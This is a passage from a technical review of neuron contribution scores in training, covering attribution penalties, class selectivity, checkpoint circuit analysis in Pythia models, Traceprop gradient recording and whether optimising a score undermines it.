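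In a ReLU network, the basic rule scores each connection by multiplying its weight by the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. During training, a large weight therefore changes faster than a small one with the same derivative, and a weight of zero never changes. Weber and colleagues report that this scaling produces sparse networks that are easy to prune. They focus on classification with fully connected and convolutional networks, and include only simple examples with transformers.

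### Penalties on scores

A more direct approach is to add a score to the loss, so that training changes the weights to make the score smaller or larger. According to *Unveiling the Power of Sparse Neural Networks for Feature Selection* (Atashgahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024), many researchers have penalised attributions this way to improve what a network learns. If the score contains a gradient, the penalty also requires second derivatives.

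A score that uses only activations avoids this. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) penalised class selectivity, which measures how much more strongly a channel responds to one class than to the others. If a channel's average activation is 6 for that class and 2 for the others, its selectivity is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. Selectivity isn't a contribution score, since a channel can respond to a single class without affecting the prediction, but the experiment shows what can happen when a neuron score is used in training.

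Researchers trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers. When the penalty applied from the start, the network learned significantly less well. When the penalty began after five epochs, final accuracy was about the same as without it.

Removing neurons at different stages of training gave similar results. In most of the early and middle layers, removing the most selective channels did more damage in the first few epochs than later. But removing random channels did even more damage at every stage, so high selectivity was never a good sign that a channel in those layers was important. In the last group of layers, selective channels were more important than random ones throughout training.

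A penalty can therefore be harmful at one stage of training and almost harmless at another. SPCP starts with a high threshold for a similar reason, and Xu and Yang found that lower starting values disrupted early learning.

### Scoring saved checkpoints

Someone who only wants to know how a network's neurons change can analyse checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, did this for subject-verb agreement in Pythia language models, using phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". At each checkpoint, the researchers gave every MLP neuron a relevance score and ranked the neurons. They then looked for the smallest top-ranked group that passed two tests:

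- Replacing the group's activations with averages removes at least half of the model's preference for the correct verb.
- Replacing them with their values on the matching phrase, "The key to the cabinet", moves the preference at least halfway to the other verb.

The larger, billion-parameter model got 99.0% of the examples right after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, and 94.8% at the end. But the neurons behind this behaviour kept changing. The smallest group at the subject's position shrank from 42 neurons at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, then grew back to 41 by step 50,000. Over the same period, a different attention head became the main one carrying the subject's number to the verb. In the end, 18 neurons and that head accounted for most of the behaviour.

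Ten smaller models also tended to use fewer neurons as training went on. The two exceptions were models whose loss had jumped during training, and the number of neurons they used rose sharply at about the same time. Accuracy alone would not have revealed most of these changes, and a profile from step 2,000 would describe the final model badly.

Computing the scores takes very little time compared with training. Each Pythia training step processes about two million tokens, while 400 pairs of five-token phrases contain only 4,000. Testing the groups takes longer because each test requires rerunning the model with changed activations, so the researchers tried only group sizes that were powers of two and estimated the values in between.

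Atashgahi and colleagues instead add up scores from the whole of training. To find which inputs matter most to small networks, they use the derivative of each output with respect to each input. Using the full history gave better selections, which suggests that earlier scores can still be useful for a general ranking even after the weights have changed.

### Recording scores inside the training step

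A training step computes the gradient for every example, combines them, and discards the individual gradients. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) keeps compressed copies of them to identify later which training examples influenced a prediction. For a connection from neuron i to neuron j, one example's gradient is the activation of i times the derivative of the loss with respect to j's total input. Traceprop records both numbers as they pass through the network and compresses the products before storing them.

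Nautiyal measured how much training time Traceprop added when fine-tuning Pythia models with LoRA, which trains small added layers and leaves the original weights unchanged. Traceprop added 2.6% for a model with one billion parameters and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion, compared with 10.7% and 27.0% for the best existing tool. The two models used different number formats, so these figures do not show how the overhead grows with model size.

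The same technique could provide neuron scores. Multiplying each neuron's recorded activation by the derivative of the loss with respect to that activation gives its gradient-times-activation score for each example. This takes one multiplication per neuron instead of one per weight.

Scores based on the loss shrink as the network becomes more confident. For classifiers trained with cross-entropy, this can be corrected by dividing the score by −(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The result is the neuron's contribution to the correct logit minus its average contribution to the other logits, weighted by their probabilities. With p = 0.9, for example, a loss-based score of −0.3 becomes +3. The correction takes no extra backward pass, but for misclassified images it explains the correct label rather than the network's prediction.

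The program would need little storage if it kept only averages. Saving a score for each of VGG-16's 4,224 channels on every ImageNet training image would take about 22 gigabytes per epoch. Keeping a moving average for each channel in each class would take about 17 megabytes, and the averages would stay up to date as the weights changed.

Traceprop gives only a rough guide to the overhead this would add, because it tracks the small LoRA layers rather than a whole network. Scores can also be fast to compute without being useful. When Nautiyal looked for mislabelled examples and examples planted to give the model a hidden behaviour, Traceprop's attributions did no better than the size of each example's gradient or the similarity of the model's internal representations. The equivalent test for neuron scores would compare them with plain activations.

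### Whether training on a score makes it less trustworthy

A network rewarded during training for changing a score may do so without changing what the score was supposed to measure. Gradient times activation is vulnerable to this, for example when a neuron's activation passes through tanh, which levels off near 1.

| Activation | Gradient times activation | Fall in output if removed |
|---|---|---|
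| 1 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.995 |

A penalty on the score would push the activation up from 1, because the score falls as the function levels off. The neuron would then seem unimportant, even though the output depended on it more than before. Raising the activation would not lower the integrated gradients score with a baseline of zero, because that score here equals the full fall in the output when the activation is set to zero.

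The class selectivity experiment shows that, after the first few epochs, a score can change in a real network with little effect on the network's accuracy. So low selectivity in such a network doesn't mean that its neurons contribute less.

SPCP is safer in this respect because the cap is part of the network. The capped contributions and the bias still add up to the logit, and removing a unit changes the logit by exactly its capped contribution. But the scores no longer rank the most important units against each other, because every unit whose contribution exceeds the cap gets the same score.

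A broad spread of contributions in the last layer could also be superficial. In the cat example, the cap could lead the network to learn three whisker units instead of using the ears and fur. Each would contribute at most 4, but the fabric would activate all three, producing a logit of 12. SPCP's better detection on CIFAR-10 suggests that it does more than duplicate units. Xu and Yang's plots of more evenly spread contributions can't show whether it does, because they plot the same quantity that training limits. Removing channels from earlier layers would be a better test.

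Pruning gives more encouraging evidence. Removing neurons changes what the remaining ones do, so old scores quickly become inaccurate. When Molchanov and colleagues removed 10,000 channels from ResNet-101 at once, the error rate was 25.3%, compared with 24.6% when they removed channels gradually and kept updating the scores. In a small network, pruning by updated scores worked almost as well as pruning by the true effect of every removal. The scores remained useful even after repeated pruning, probably because the network was never rewarded for changing them. EventRPG doesn't reward the network for changing its scores either, since relevance affects only the training examples.

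Training can make a simple score more accurate. In the digit networks that Dixit and colleagues studied, penalizing the weights made weight size a much better guide to a neuron's Shapley value.

The safest way to check contribution scores is with a measure that training did not target. Yao and colleagues use relevance scores only to find candidate neurons, then change those neurons' activations to see whether they matter. Removing neurons can also be a misleading test if the network trained with dropout, because it has learned to work without some of its neurons. A small fall in the class score may then mean only that other neurons compensated.
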